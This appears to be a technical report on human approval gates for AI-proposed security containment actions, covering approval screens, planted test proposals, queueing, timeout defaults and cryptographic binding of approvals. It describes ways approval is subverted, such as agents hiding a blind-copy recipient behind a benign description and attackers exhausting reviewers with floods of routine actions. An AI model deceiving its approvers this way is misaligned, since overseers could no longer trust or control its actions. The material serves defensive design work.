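| Effect of waiting | The laptop has contacted a known criminal server six times in ten minutes, most recently 40 seconds ago |
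| Reason for asking | Company policy requires approval for isolations in the finance department |
| Evidence for | Log entry 5592, with a link to the original record |
| Evidence against, or missing | A scan found no malware. The calendar of planned maintenance is five hours old |
| What would change the proposal | Without entry 5592, the remaining evidence would not meet the rule for isolation |
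| Milder option | Block the criminal server's address at the firewall |
| Undoing it | Staff can reconnect the laptop in about a minute |
| Earlier decisions | An approver rejected the same action at 11:20 because IT staff were testing the laptop |
| Possible answers | Approve, reject with a reason, or ask a question |

The approver should see the effect of approving a request combined with earlier actions, which applies the ledger's main idea to containment. Isolating one accountant's laptop does little harm, but isolating the third of four could leave nobody to pay the suppliers. An approver who saw each request separately would miss this. The screen should also show the effect of waiting, because listing only the dangers of acting would encourage approvers to refuse.

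Evidence against the proposal needs its own line because an AI system proposing an action may leave it out. Rajhans recommends showing this evidence and stating plainly what information the system lacks. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the action is reversible. Another line should show what would change the proposal, which the software should determine by repeating its rule check without the log entry. If the AI system wrote this line instead, it could be as wrong as any of the system's other claims. The rest of the screen should likewise come from trusted code and stored records.

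The AI system's own argument can go behind a link at the bottom. Singh and colleagues advise showing evidence without a recommendation. That isn't fully possible here, because every proposal is a recommendation, but the approver can at least read the evidence first. A track record, such as "46 of the last 50 such proposals were right", is more informative than "95% confident" alone.

When time is short, the approver most needs to see the action, its effect, the effect of waiting and the main evidence. These should fit on a phone screen without scrolling, and the approver can open the rest. Even so, the volunteers needed a median of 33 seconds with the ledger, longer than CrowdStrike's fastest breakout time.

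For the most disruptive actions, a team could use what Mitchell and colleagues call a pre-commitment mechanism, in which the approver sees the evidence and writes down what they would do before seeing the AI's proposal. This protects against anchoring but adds delay, which matters most on machines such as domain controllers. A second approver who hasn't seen the first one's answer may be a better use of the same time.

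This layout is a reasonable guess based on experiments on other kinds of decisions, so a SOC that adopts it should measure whether its approvers catch more bad proposals.

### Planted test cases

A team can measure whether approvers catch bad proposals by writing some that a careful approver should reject. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries. The system presents them like any other proposal, and the team records whether the approver rejects them.

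The test cases should include the kinds of mistakes that AI systems actually make. One proposal could cite a log entry about the wrong laptop. Another could rely on an asset database that lists a machine as a spare, when recent sign-in records show that it is a domain controller. A third could rely on an unverified statement in a log that the incident manager has already agreed. The team also needs some sound proposals based on past attacks, both to measure how often approvers refuse to contain a real threat and to prevent an approver who rejects everything from getting a perfect score.

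A planted test proposal must never run, so the executor has to refuse it even if someone approves it. The label marking it as a test has to stay hidden until the approver answers. The system should then reveal the test immediately, before anyone acts on the decision. The team should stop planting tests during a serious incident, when each one takes attention away from an attack.

A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often an approver catches errors. If an approver catches eight of ten planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 44% and 97%. Catching 40 of 50 narrows the range to between 66% and 90%. A SOC that handles 200 proposals a month and uses one in 40 as a test would need ten months to collect 50 results. Planting errors more often would be quicker, but approvers who expect an error in every fifth proposal would check more carefully than they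 normally do, and the measured catch rate would be too high. It therefore makes sense to combine the whole team's results, at least at first.

Teams can also watch for indirect signs of careless review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether approvers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, because an approver may have become faster with experience. They are also easy to game, because approvers who know their review times are tracked can leave the page open while they do something else.

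Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results to judge performance. They suggest responding to missed test cases with a break, a change of task or more training. Telling approvers that they are being tested and how the results are used would make the practice fairer and might keep them more alert.

The result may also change which actions need approval. If approvers catch too few of the planted errors in laptop isolations to make asking them worthwhile, the team could try a better approval screen and test again, or let the software isolate laptops without approval so that approvers can focus on the servers.

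## How long can a proposal wait, and what if nobody answers?

Isolating a laptop does much less good once the intruder has moved to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to make that move in 2025, an interval known as breakout time. CrowdStrike's average was 48 minutes a year earlier and almost two hours in its 2018 report, according to Columbus's *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (2026). ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of four minutes. ReliaQuest sells AI security operations, and its figures come from its own customers' incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026).

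The 29 minutes start at the break-in, so an approver never gets all of them. If the monitoring tools take ten minutes to raise an alert and the AI system takes four to investigate it (about as long as Anthropic's system takes), the approver has 15 minutes left.

Some attackers can steal data without moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group, Snarky Spider, that tricks employees over the phone, takes over the account they use to sign in to all their online services, and copies data from those services. It has gone from takeover to theft in under five minutes. Isolating a computer would not stop this, but revoking the employee's sessions might. Other thefts take longer. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) cites findings from Unit 42, the incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, that the fastest quarter of intrusions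 took 72 minutes from first access to data theft, down from 285 minutes a year earlier.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports a widely quoted median of 22 seconds, but this is the time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-over of the access to another group. The time is so short because the first group often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. Mandiant's median dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside before anyone notices, was 14 days. In an intrusion that has already lasted two weeks, waiting ten more minutes for approval will often matter little, unless the alert came because the intruder had just started to steal or destroy something.

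AI agents are making the fastest attacks faster. Columbus describes an agent inside an Argentine healthcare organisation that changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the domain controller. In July 2026 an agent completed a whole attack on one of Amazon's undefended decoy servers in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. Attacks on real networks can take longer. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes agents doing in that time what Unit 42 estimated would take people two weeks. The security company Rapid7 reports that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks. An approver who answers within ten minutes would therefore be in time for many attacks but too late for the quickest.

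### How long the queue makes a proposal wait

Proposals wait even when the approver never leaves the desk. Suppose one approver needs six minutes on average for each proposal, and five proposals arrive every hour. The approver is busy only half the time, but some proposals arrive while the approver is reading another one and have to wait.

The simplest model of this is called M/M/1. It assumes that proposals arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around a fixed average, and that one person handles everything in order of arrival. If λ proposals arrive per hour and the approver can handle μ, then

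**average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (μ − λ) hours**

At five proposals an hour, the average time to a decision is 1/(10 − 5) of an hour, or 12 minutes, with six spent waiting and six under review. At nine an hour, it is an hour, including 54 minutes of waiting. In the model, the share of proposals still undecided after *t* hours is e^(−(μ − λ)*t*).

| Proposals per hour | Average time to decision | No decision after 15 minutes | No decision after 29 minutes |
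|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 minutes | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 29% | 9% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 61% | 38% |
| 9 | 60 minutes | 78% | 62% |

When an approver is busy 90% of the time, 78% of proposals miss a 15-minute limit, even though a manager might think that workload efficient. If ten proposals arrive an hour, the queue grows indefinitely.

Small changes in review time have large effects near that limit. With nine proposals an hour, cutting the average review from six minutes to five reduces the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to 20. If reviews average seven minutes, the approver can never catch up. Adding a second approver who shares the queue, with reviews still averaging six minutes, reduces the average time to a decision to about seven and a half minutes.

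A single attack can set off many proposals at once, so real proposals don't arrive independently. If 20 arrive together, one approver needs two hours to finish them, and the average proposal waits 63 minutes for its decision. Taking the most urgent first helps if the others can wait.

The model also assumes that the approver works at the same speed all day. A tired approver may slow down, which lengthens the queue, or may start approving without reading, which shortens it. At nine proposals an hour, an approver who drops from six minutes per review to three cuts the average time to a decision from an hour to five and a half minutes. Because careless reviews can shorten waiting times, a team that tracks those times also needs to plant test proposals to check that approvers are reading carefully.

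### *Oversight Has a Capacity*

Sending a reviewer more proposals can let more dangerous actions through, according to a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by the independent researcher Turan (2026). He collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting a folder or deploying a program, many chosen because they were hard to judge. He labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions that should never run. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and an AI model scored the rest. Actions below a chosen score ran at once, and the others went to a simulated reviewer.

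Turan gave the reviewer a capacity, *C*. After ℓ reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))**

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% of them at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the score above which actions went to the reviewer and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the software never sent them for review or because the reviewer missed them.

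| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer never tired, the best policy would be to send them almost every action, because the AI model was poor at separating safe actions from dangerous ones and Turan counted letting a forbidden action run as 50 times as bad as asking a needless question. Fatigue reverses this advice because every needless question leaves the reviewer less attention for dangerous actions.

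Turan says that this result follows from the fatigue he assumed. No humans took part, and the three reviewers he used to test whether people would agree on what is risky were AI personas, which agreed only moderately. The percentages won't carry over to a SOC, since two-thirds of his actions were dangerous and none concerned containment. His simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas a real one can take a break or hand over to the next shift. The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that a team should not assume it becomes safer by adding proposals to the queue. It doesn't show how many proposals are too many, so a team would have to measure that on its own approvers.

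An attacker could tire the reviewer on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 routine actions got the malicious one through 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy. In a SOC, an intruder could similarly set off noisy alerts on unimportant machines. Combining duplicate proposals would make this harder.

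### Four things a system can do at the deadline

Each proposal needs a deadline, and the system needs a timeout default, which is what it does if nobody answers in time. Timeouts can be common even when the approver is at work throughout. In the M/M/1 model, with five proposals an hour and a 15-minute deadline, up to 29% of proposals would expire. The true share would be somewhat lower because expired proposals leave the queue, which shortens the wait for the rest.

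At night the share can be far higher. Darktrace's *To be XOR not to be* describes a customer whose machine was infected with malware used to flood websites with traffic. Darktrace's analysts sent several warnings, but the customer did not isolate the machine until a few hours after the break-in, probably because it was early morning and its staff were not yet online. Darktrace uses the case to promote its automatic response product, but if the staff were offline, a better approval screen would not have helped.

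If the default is to **reject**, the action does not run when nobody answers. This suits actions that cannot be undone, such as wiping a disk or permanently deleting email. It is a poor choice for most other containment, because an intrusion at 3 a.m. with no approver available goes uncontained, just as if someone had read the evidence and refused. An attacker could also flood the queue so that a correct proposal expires.

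The system can **escalate to another person**, paging a second approver and then perhaps a third. If each has a 70% chance of answering within five minutes, only about 3% of proposals would still have no answer after three people and 15 minutes. Paging all three at once would shorten this to five minutes but interrupt more people. The 3% estimate is too low if all three are likely to be asleep or on the same call about another incident, which is when the team most needs an answer. Escalation suits actions where both a mistake and a delay could do serious harm, such as isolating a domain controller. The last person may not answer either, so the system still needs one of the other defaults.

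If nobody answers, the system can **execute** the action, treating silence as consent. This suits actions that do little harm if they are wrong, such as revoking one employee's sessions. But if an organisation will let an action run without review after ten minutes, it should usually let it run immediately. The delay is worthwhile only if approvers often stop mistakes in that time. Executing by default is also dangerous for larger actions, because an attacker who can plant false evidence and keep the approvers busy could make the SOC disconnect its own servers.

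With **temporary containment**, the software acts immediately, and the action lapses unless an approver confirms it. Microsoft's time-limited isolation of workstations is similar. This default limits the harm from a mistake because the disruption ends even if nobody notices the error.

A short calculation shows when temporary containment is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *a* the damage an attacker does per minute, and *w* the disruption per minute if the alarm is false. Each minute of containment prevents *pa* of damage on average and causes (1 − *p*)*w* of disruption. Containment is therefore worthwhile when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*w*, which is the same as

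***p* > *w* / (*a* + *w*)**

Suppose an attacker on an employee's laptop does $50 of damage a minute, and wrongly isolating the laptop costs $10 a minute in lost work. The software should isolate the laptop if the chance of a real attack is above about 17%. Now suppose an attacker on a payroll server on payday does $100 of damage a minute, and wrongly isolating the server costs $500 a minute. The threshold rises to 83%. This calculation assumes that both harms build up steadily and that the disruption stops when the containment does. Those assumptions fail if the server takes an hour to restart, or if the attacker needs only one more minute to copy the passwords.

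If the temporary isolation ends before anyone wakes up, the laptop reconnects and the intruder can carry on. An hour may be enough for a team with someone on call, while a small company with no night shift might need the isolation to last until morning. The system should page people again shortly before the isolation ends. It might renew the isolation once, but unlimited renewals would let it contain the laptop permanently without approval.

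Applied to particular actions, the defaults might look like this:

| Action | If nobody has answered | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one employee's sessions | Execute, preferably without waiting | She can sign in again, and nobody can restore the old sessions, so a temporary version is impossible |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Isolate at once for an hour | A mistake costs one person an hour's work |
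| Disable an employee's account | Disable at once until the next working day | At night she probably isn't using it |
| Disable a service account | Escalate | A stopped payroll job may go unnoticed after the account is working again |
| Block a domain | Block at once for an hour if staff rarely use it; otherwise escalate | The name may belong to an important supplier |
| Block DNS changes | Freeze changes at once for a few hours | Lookups keep working, but engineers may soon need to make a change |
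| Isolate a domain controller | Escalate, and block only the suspicious traffic meanwhile | Full isolation could stop everyone from signing in |
| Permanently delete email | Reject, and move the messages to quarantine | Staff can restore a message from quarantine |

These choices are judgements, not test results. A hospital might refuse to let the system isolate any computer on a ward, even for an hour, without a person's approval.

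### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule to pause its own training and testing of AI models when in doubt. The company announced the rule in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system first flags the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to prove the alert false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause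 the activity.

The rule covers reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For Astra, OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever the model is used with tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

If a SOC rejects unanswered proposals, suspicious activity continues while staff are unsure, whereas OpenAI's rule requires staff to justify letting it continue. That rule is easier for OpenAI to follow than for most organisations, because a paused training run can resume later with some loss of time and money, while a hospital that loses a server may have to turn patients away.

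The rule still depends on people to act, and the announcement does not say that software will pause the run if nobody responds to the page. The two half-hours could also add up to an hour, long enough for an AI agent to issue about 1,500 commands at the rate Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, gave Columbus for AI attackers. A SOC that adopted the rule would need a much shorter deadline for an intruder, and would need to contain the intruder temporarily while its staff investigated.

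### The dispute over prior approval

Some in the industry want security systems to act without asking people first. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and stop threats at machine speed. Meyers, quoted by CrowdStrike (2026), says security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win. According to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, Microsoft found in its latest annual report on digital threats that AI has cut parts of an attack from days to minutes, and it urges investment in AI defences that can match this speed.

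Critics of requiring human approval argue that speed is the main reason to automate a response, and that a process that needs human approval is only as fast as the person approving it. An AI system that investigates in four minutes saves little time if its proposal then waits an hour. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) also predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousand, and no team could read every request from that many.

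But a fast verdict may still be wrong. In the tests by Barnes and by Tsegai and colleagues, models often contained harmless machines or dismissed real attacks. Newer models may do better, but a vendor that wants customers to give up approval should show how often its system is wrong as well as how quickly it acts.

The speed comparisons are also weaker evidence about approval than they seem. ReliaQuest claims that organisations using AI and automation can contain threats within four minutes, against up to 16 hours by hand. This compares a good automated result with a very slow manual one. Manual work also includes finding the alert, investigating it and carrying out the action, all of which software can do in a system that still requires a person's approval. In such a system, approval adds only the time the person takes to answer, such as six minutes.

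The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer group that AI agents attacked in September 2026, published times for each stage of its response. According to Columbus, the institute detected the attack in 19 minutes on average, took 19 hours to mount a first response and needed another nine hours to contain the attack. The volunteers spent part of that time assembling in person and working out a plan. Automatic isolation might have saved many of those hours, but so might an approver on call with a prepared proposal. The case is therefore a much stronger argument for keeping an approver available than for removing the approval step.

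Most of the published speed figures come from companies that profit if customers worry about speed. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, ReliaQuest and Darktrace all sell automated defences. Mandiant sells incident response, and its owner, Google, sells security software. Rapid7, whose finding about human attackers is more reassuring, sells managed detection and response. The figures may well be accurate, especially since competitors CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest report similar averages. But the companies choose what to measure, and none of these speed figures shows how many harmless machines automatic containment disconnected.

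A fairer test would run the same incidents with and without an approval gate and count both late and mistaken containments. It should include temporary containment as a third option, because this provides most of the speed that advocates of autonomy want and still lets a person decide whether the action lasts. Temporary containment looks better than either side's position for laptops. It works less well for domain controllers, where even a short isolation is disruptive and where the agent in Argentina needed only 17 minutes to take the passwords.

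## How does the system verify that the approved action is the one that runs?

The executor sent the command to revoke the clerk's sessions two seconds after Tom approved it. Even a short gap leaves room for three kinds of failure. The parameters may change, so that the executor isolates a different laptop from the one on the approver's screen. The approval may be used twice, so that an account is disabled again after staff have re-enabled it. Or the executor may run exactly the approved action after circumstances have changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives the example of a company that blocks a supplier just after someone has approved paying its invoice.

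In this last problem, which programmers call "time of check to time of use", a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old information. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in AI agents by reviewing 66 office tasks, such as reading a calendar and then acting on it. They judged by hand that 56 of the tasks relied on an earlier reading that could go stale. That figure includes every task where they thought the failure was possible, whether or not it occurred.

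They then tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences lowered the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that watched for risky pairs of steps found at most a quarter of them. Merging a check and the action that depends on it into a single tool worked better, and shortened the time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks.

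Merging the check and the action into one step doesn't work when a person has to approve the action after the check. The approver may take ten minutes, and nobody can stop a company's systems from changing in that time. A practical solution is to check again after approval, just before the action runs. *Atomicity for Agents (2026)* proposes this for agents that use web browsers, where the page can change while the agent chooses what to click.

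Effect binding ties an approval to the exact action, target and parameters, so the approval is valid for nothing else. A one-time number prevents the approval from being reused. Rechecking the preconditions before the action runs catches anything relevant that has changed since the approval.

### One form and one digest

Two programs can describe the same action differently. One may list the target before the action and the other after it, or write "FIN-031" where the other writes "fin-031". The system therefore converts each proposal into a canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same text and different actions never do. For a freeze on edits to a company's DNS records, the text might be:

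```
{"action":"freeze_dns_changes","expected_version":41,"minutes":120,"zone":"example.com"}
```

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, uses an existing scheme that fixes details such as field order and number format. That scheme doesn't account for different names for the same machine, so the system needs further rules. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, wrote such rules for Agent Step-Up, an approval system they built as a reference design. Agent Step-Up converts email addresses to lower case, expands file paths in full, and refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. A SOC would also want to replace a laptop's name with its permanent identifier, because IT staff may give the name to another machine.

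Small differences in the rules can block valid approvals. When Kodathala and colleagues tested an approval design from Microsoft, three of five sample decimal numbers would have come out differently in software written in another programming language. The approval would then fail to match, and the action would not run. That is safer than running the wrong action, but during an attack it blocks a correct containment action.

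The system next computes a digest of the canonical form. A digest is a short fingerprint of a text, produced by a mathematical function such as SHA-256. Changing 41 to 42, or one letter of the domain, produces a completely different digest, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. An approval that contains the digest is therefore tied to every detail in the form.

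The digest covers only what is in the form. If the form left out the duration, a two-hour freeze could become permanent without changing the digest.

### A screen built from the stored action

Approvers can't read digests, so binding protects them only if the screen shows what the digest covers. Schrock requires the approval software to build its display from the exact action rather than from a separate description. A description written by the AI system may be wrong or influenced by an attacker.

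Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 current AI models from nine vendors as approvers. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address but describes only the email the user wanted. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description, but refused it when they saw a card that trusted code had built from the pending action and that listed both recipients.

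| | Agent's description | Card built from the action |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests refused (23 cases) | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless near misses refused (11 cases) | 0% | 16% |

The size of the rise depends partly on the choice of cases. Some descriptions left out the bad detail entirely, so the models had nothing to flag and caught none of those cases. When the description happened to repeat a suspicious web address, the models already caught 96% of those cases. With the card, the models did worst when someone had substituted a plausible value, but they still caught 88% of those cases.

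Most of the needless refusals came from placeholder text that Kodathala and colleagues had put where a real message would go, which 88 of the 103 refusals cited. Without those 88 refusals, the models would have refused about 2% of the harmless requests. A real approval screen could cause similar trouble if it showed a machine's internal identifier where approvers expected a name.

No people took part, so the 98% does not estimate how often a SOC's staff would catch a bad proposal. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment also improved with fuller screens, but only from 45% to 76%.

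*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that use a web browser. The card takes the recipient, amount and destination from the web form the browser is about to submit, not from the button's label, which an attacker may have written. In 293 trials on test pages, 78% of attacks succeeded with no approval step, 72% with a prompt that repeated the button's label, and none with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% with no approval step.

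The approver in those trials was a fixed rule that refused every action the software had marked as high-risk, so the zero result does not show whether a person would have heeded the warning. In one attack, the page changed the recipient after the approval, when the approver could no longer notice. The software stopped that attack by comparing the outgoing request with the approved action. The 72% figure also depends on a rule, which simulates a person who believes a harmless-looking label, but it illustrates how little an approval step achieves if an attacker can write the approval question.

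It is less certain whether the screen should also include the AI system's own explanation. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote let through 54% of attacks when shown the trusted card and the explanation, and 5% when shown the card alone. The 15 AI models made almost the same decisions with and without the explanation. Some tired analysts probably behave like the trusting approver, which is a reason to keep the explanation behind a link.

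### An approval that works once

When the approver accepts, the system writes a record with at least four parts: the approver's identity, the digest, a one-time number and an expiry time. Schrock requires the one-time number to contain at least 128 random bits, so nobody can guess it and it will practically never repeat. His draft also adds the version of the policy in force to the record, so an approval given under old rules can't satisfy new ones.

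His sample approval expires after 15 minutes, as does one in teaching slides from UT Austin. That is long for containment, because the executor normally starts within seconds. Two minutes would leave enough time to retry after a network fault and less time for conditions to change. This limit is separate from the deadline for answering. A proposal might wait half an hour for approval, and the approval would then last two minutes.

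An ordinary log entry can't replace an approval record tied to the exact action. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the action Alice saw. In their design, the program that carries out the action also checks the approval record, and any change to the action after approval makes the record invalid. They rebuilt such records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance, and reproduced the stored digests wherever the data contained them. This suggests the design is feasible, but they did not compare it with an approval system in real use.

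In Agent Step-Up, the approver's phone also signs the digest with a passkey, a secret key that the phone holds and the AI system can't reach. The signature ties the approval to one person's device but doesn't show whether that person was entitled to approve.

### The executor's last check

The executor now has an approved proposal and does the following:

1. It reads the stored action and ignores any copy that the AI system sends.
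2. It recomputes the digest and compares it with the one in the approval.
3. It checks that the approval has not expired and that nobody has used it.
4. It compares the preconditions with the current state of the systems concerned.
5. It marks the approval as used and sends the command.

Steps 3 to 5 should be indivisible. Within the approval database, a conditional command like the one that stopped Priya and Tom from both deciding the same proposal also stops two copies of the executor from both using the same approval.

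Preconditions are harder to verify because another system, such as the DNS service, usually holds the facts. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a setup where one system checked permission and another made the change. They deliberately timed some other changes to occur between the check and the action, and 9.1% of all decisions led to an unsafe result. The remedy is to send the condition with the command, for example "do this only if the zone is still at version 41", so that the receiving system checks and acts in one step.

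Some security tools don't accept conditions. For these, the executor should check as late as possible, but a small gap remains between the check and the action. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems (2026)* also describes how a fact can change and change back before the final check, as when an operator pauses a production line and restarts it. The check passes even though the condition did not hold throughout. A version number that increases with each change would reveal this.

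A crash can also cause an approval to be used twice. If the executor sends the command and crashes before marking the approval as used, a restarted copy may send it again. If it marks the approval first and crashes before sending the command, the action may never run. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the approval before sending the command and attach an identifier derived from the approval to the command. The executor can then safely resend the command after a failure, provided the receiving system recognises the identifier and ignores repeats. Otherwise, the proposal moves to the "outcome unknown" state.

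Every executor also has to check the same store of used approvals. Schrock notes that a signed approval alone can't prove that no other executor has already used it. Restoring the store from an old backup could also allow reuse, since an approval used an hour ago would look unused, but a short expiry limits the damage.

These checks fail if the AI system can bypass the executor, so Bindschaedler and colleagues give the credential for the final action only to the program that checks the approval. Many products lack protection at an earlier step, when the approval is bound to a specific action. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this binding in eight agent runtimes, and in four of them the action that ran could differ from the one a person had approved.

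### Freezing a DNS zone at version 41

A DNS zone is the set of records for one domain. Suppose an AI system detects that an unfamiliar computer has signed in to the account that manages example.com. It proposes blocking all edits to the zone for two hours. The zone is at version 41, and the approver sees that every record in it is correct.

The approver accepts at 14:09:00. The executor runs other actions first and reaches this one 40 seconds later. Meanwhile, an engineer saves a planned change, which raises the zone to version 42.

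| Check | In the approval | At 14:09:40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest of the stored action | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | Pass |
| Approval already used | No | No | Pass |
| Approval still valid | Until 14:11:00 | 14:09:40 | Pass |
| Version of the zone | 41 | 42 | **Fail** |

The digest check passes because nobody has altered the action, which still lists 41 as the expected version. The version check fails because the live zone is now at version 42. The executor sends no command and marks the old approval as withdrawn. The software then returns the proposal to the queue with version 42, a new digest and a note of what changed.

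Stopping can matter even when the engineer's change was legitimate. Suppose it was the first of two edits that move the company's email to a new provider. Version 42 directs incoming mail to that provider, and version 43, due ten minutes later, will authorise it to send mail on the company's behalf. A freeze between them would block the second edit, and other companies might start rejecting the company's mail. The approver could not have considered this risk when reviewing version 41.

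The software also can't determine from the number 42 whether the change was legitimate. If the intruder had made it, the freeze would preserve a false record and stop the engineers from correcting it. The approver therefore needs to see which record changed, who changed it and whether the change is in the register of planned changes. The approver might then let the engineer finish before freezing the zone, or have someone restore version 41 first.

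This check leaves the zone open in the meantime, so anyone who can edit the zone, including the intruder, could keep delaying the freeze. Temporary containment avoids this problem. If the software immediately freezes the zone for a few hours, as suggested in the earlier table of defaults, the zone's version can't change while people decide whether to keep the freeze.

Real DNS services offer most of the parts needed. Azure DNS gives each zone and each set of records an Etag, a label that changes whenever that zone or set is updated. A program can send the Etag it read earlier with an edit, and the service rejects the edit if the label no longer matches. A DNS zone also has a serial number, but Azure does not raise it automatically, so an executor that relied on it could miss a change. Since record sets have their own Etags, a team should test whether editing a set also changes the zone's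 Etag. A digest of all the records would be a safer way to identify the zone's version.

To freeze a zone, Microsoft recommends a read-only lock, which prevents all changes to it. Placing a lock is a separate request from editing the zone, so the Etag check doesn't automatically cover it. An executor could place the lock, read the records once they can no longer change, and remove the lock if the records differ from the ones the approver saw.

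### Checking the version or checking the facts

A version check reacts to every change, whether or not it matters. If the engineer had only corrected a typo in a note, the freeze would still have gone back to the queue. The alternative is to check only the facts that make the action safe, such as "no planned change to this zone is under way".

Zheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16 kinds of administrative action, including restarting a job and disabling a former employee's account. They changed the data just before each action ran, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in a way that made the action wrong.

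| Check before acting | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Unsafe results from foreseen hazards | Unforeseen hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed anywhere | 100% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| This record's version is the same | 80% | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| The listed facts still hold | 0% | 0 | 5 of 5 |

With no check, 45.5% of the actions had unsafe results. All three checks prevented these results when the designers had listed the hazard. The fact check also let far more legitimate work finish, but it missed all five unlisted hazards, such as a new job that depended on a file awaiting deletion. The version check caught three of the five. The other two involved changes to records other than the target, so the target's version did not change.

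The 80% figure reflects the test's design, in which Zheng and colleagues had 80% of the harmless changes touch the record itself. In a SOC, the figure would depend on how often each record changes. A laptop's monitoring record may change every few seconds, so a version check would block almost every isolation. Checking specific facts works better there, such as whether the laptop still belongs to the accountant, whether anyone has already isolated it, and whether an analyst has marked the alert as false. A DNS zone may change only a few times a week, so checking its version would cause few interruptions and might catch something the team had not thought to check.

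Whichever check a team chooses, trusted software should supply the expected value. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number that the AI model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe results, because some models copied the number wrongly. One model did so in 44% of its proposals. If the AI system in the DNS example had written 42 by mistake, the check would have passed. When the software recorded the version itself as it fetched the data, no unsafe results occurred. The models were small, and larger ones probably copy numbers more reliably, but teams don't need to rely on that because software can record the version.

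The message an AI system receives after a failed check also affects whether it repeats the unsafe action. Models told only that the version had changed, and given a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried the same unsafe action again 48% of the time. Those told which condition had failed, and its current value, did so 1.6% of the time. In a SOC, including this detail would keep many pointless proposals out of the queue.

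### What the Agent Step-Up tests and proof cover

Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval needs if it is to protect against a compromised agent:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Independence | The agent can't produce or intercept an approval |
| Effect binding | The approval covers exactly the action that runs |
| Single use | The approval expires and works once |
| Trusted display | Trusted code builds the screen, and different actions always look different |
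| Verifiable record | An outsider can check whose device signed which action |
| Limited delegation | Permission for "similar" actions stays within limits the approver signed |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't win approval by asking again and again |

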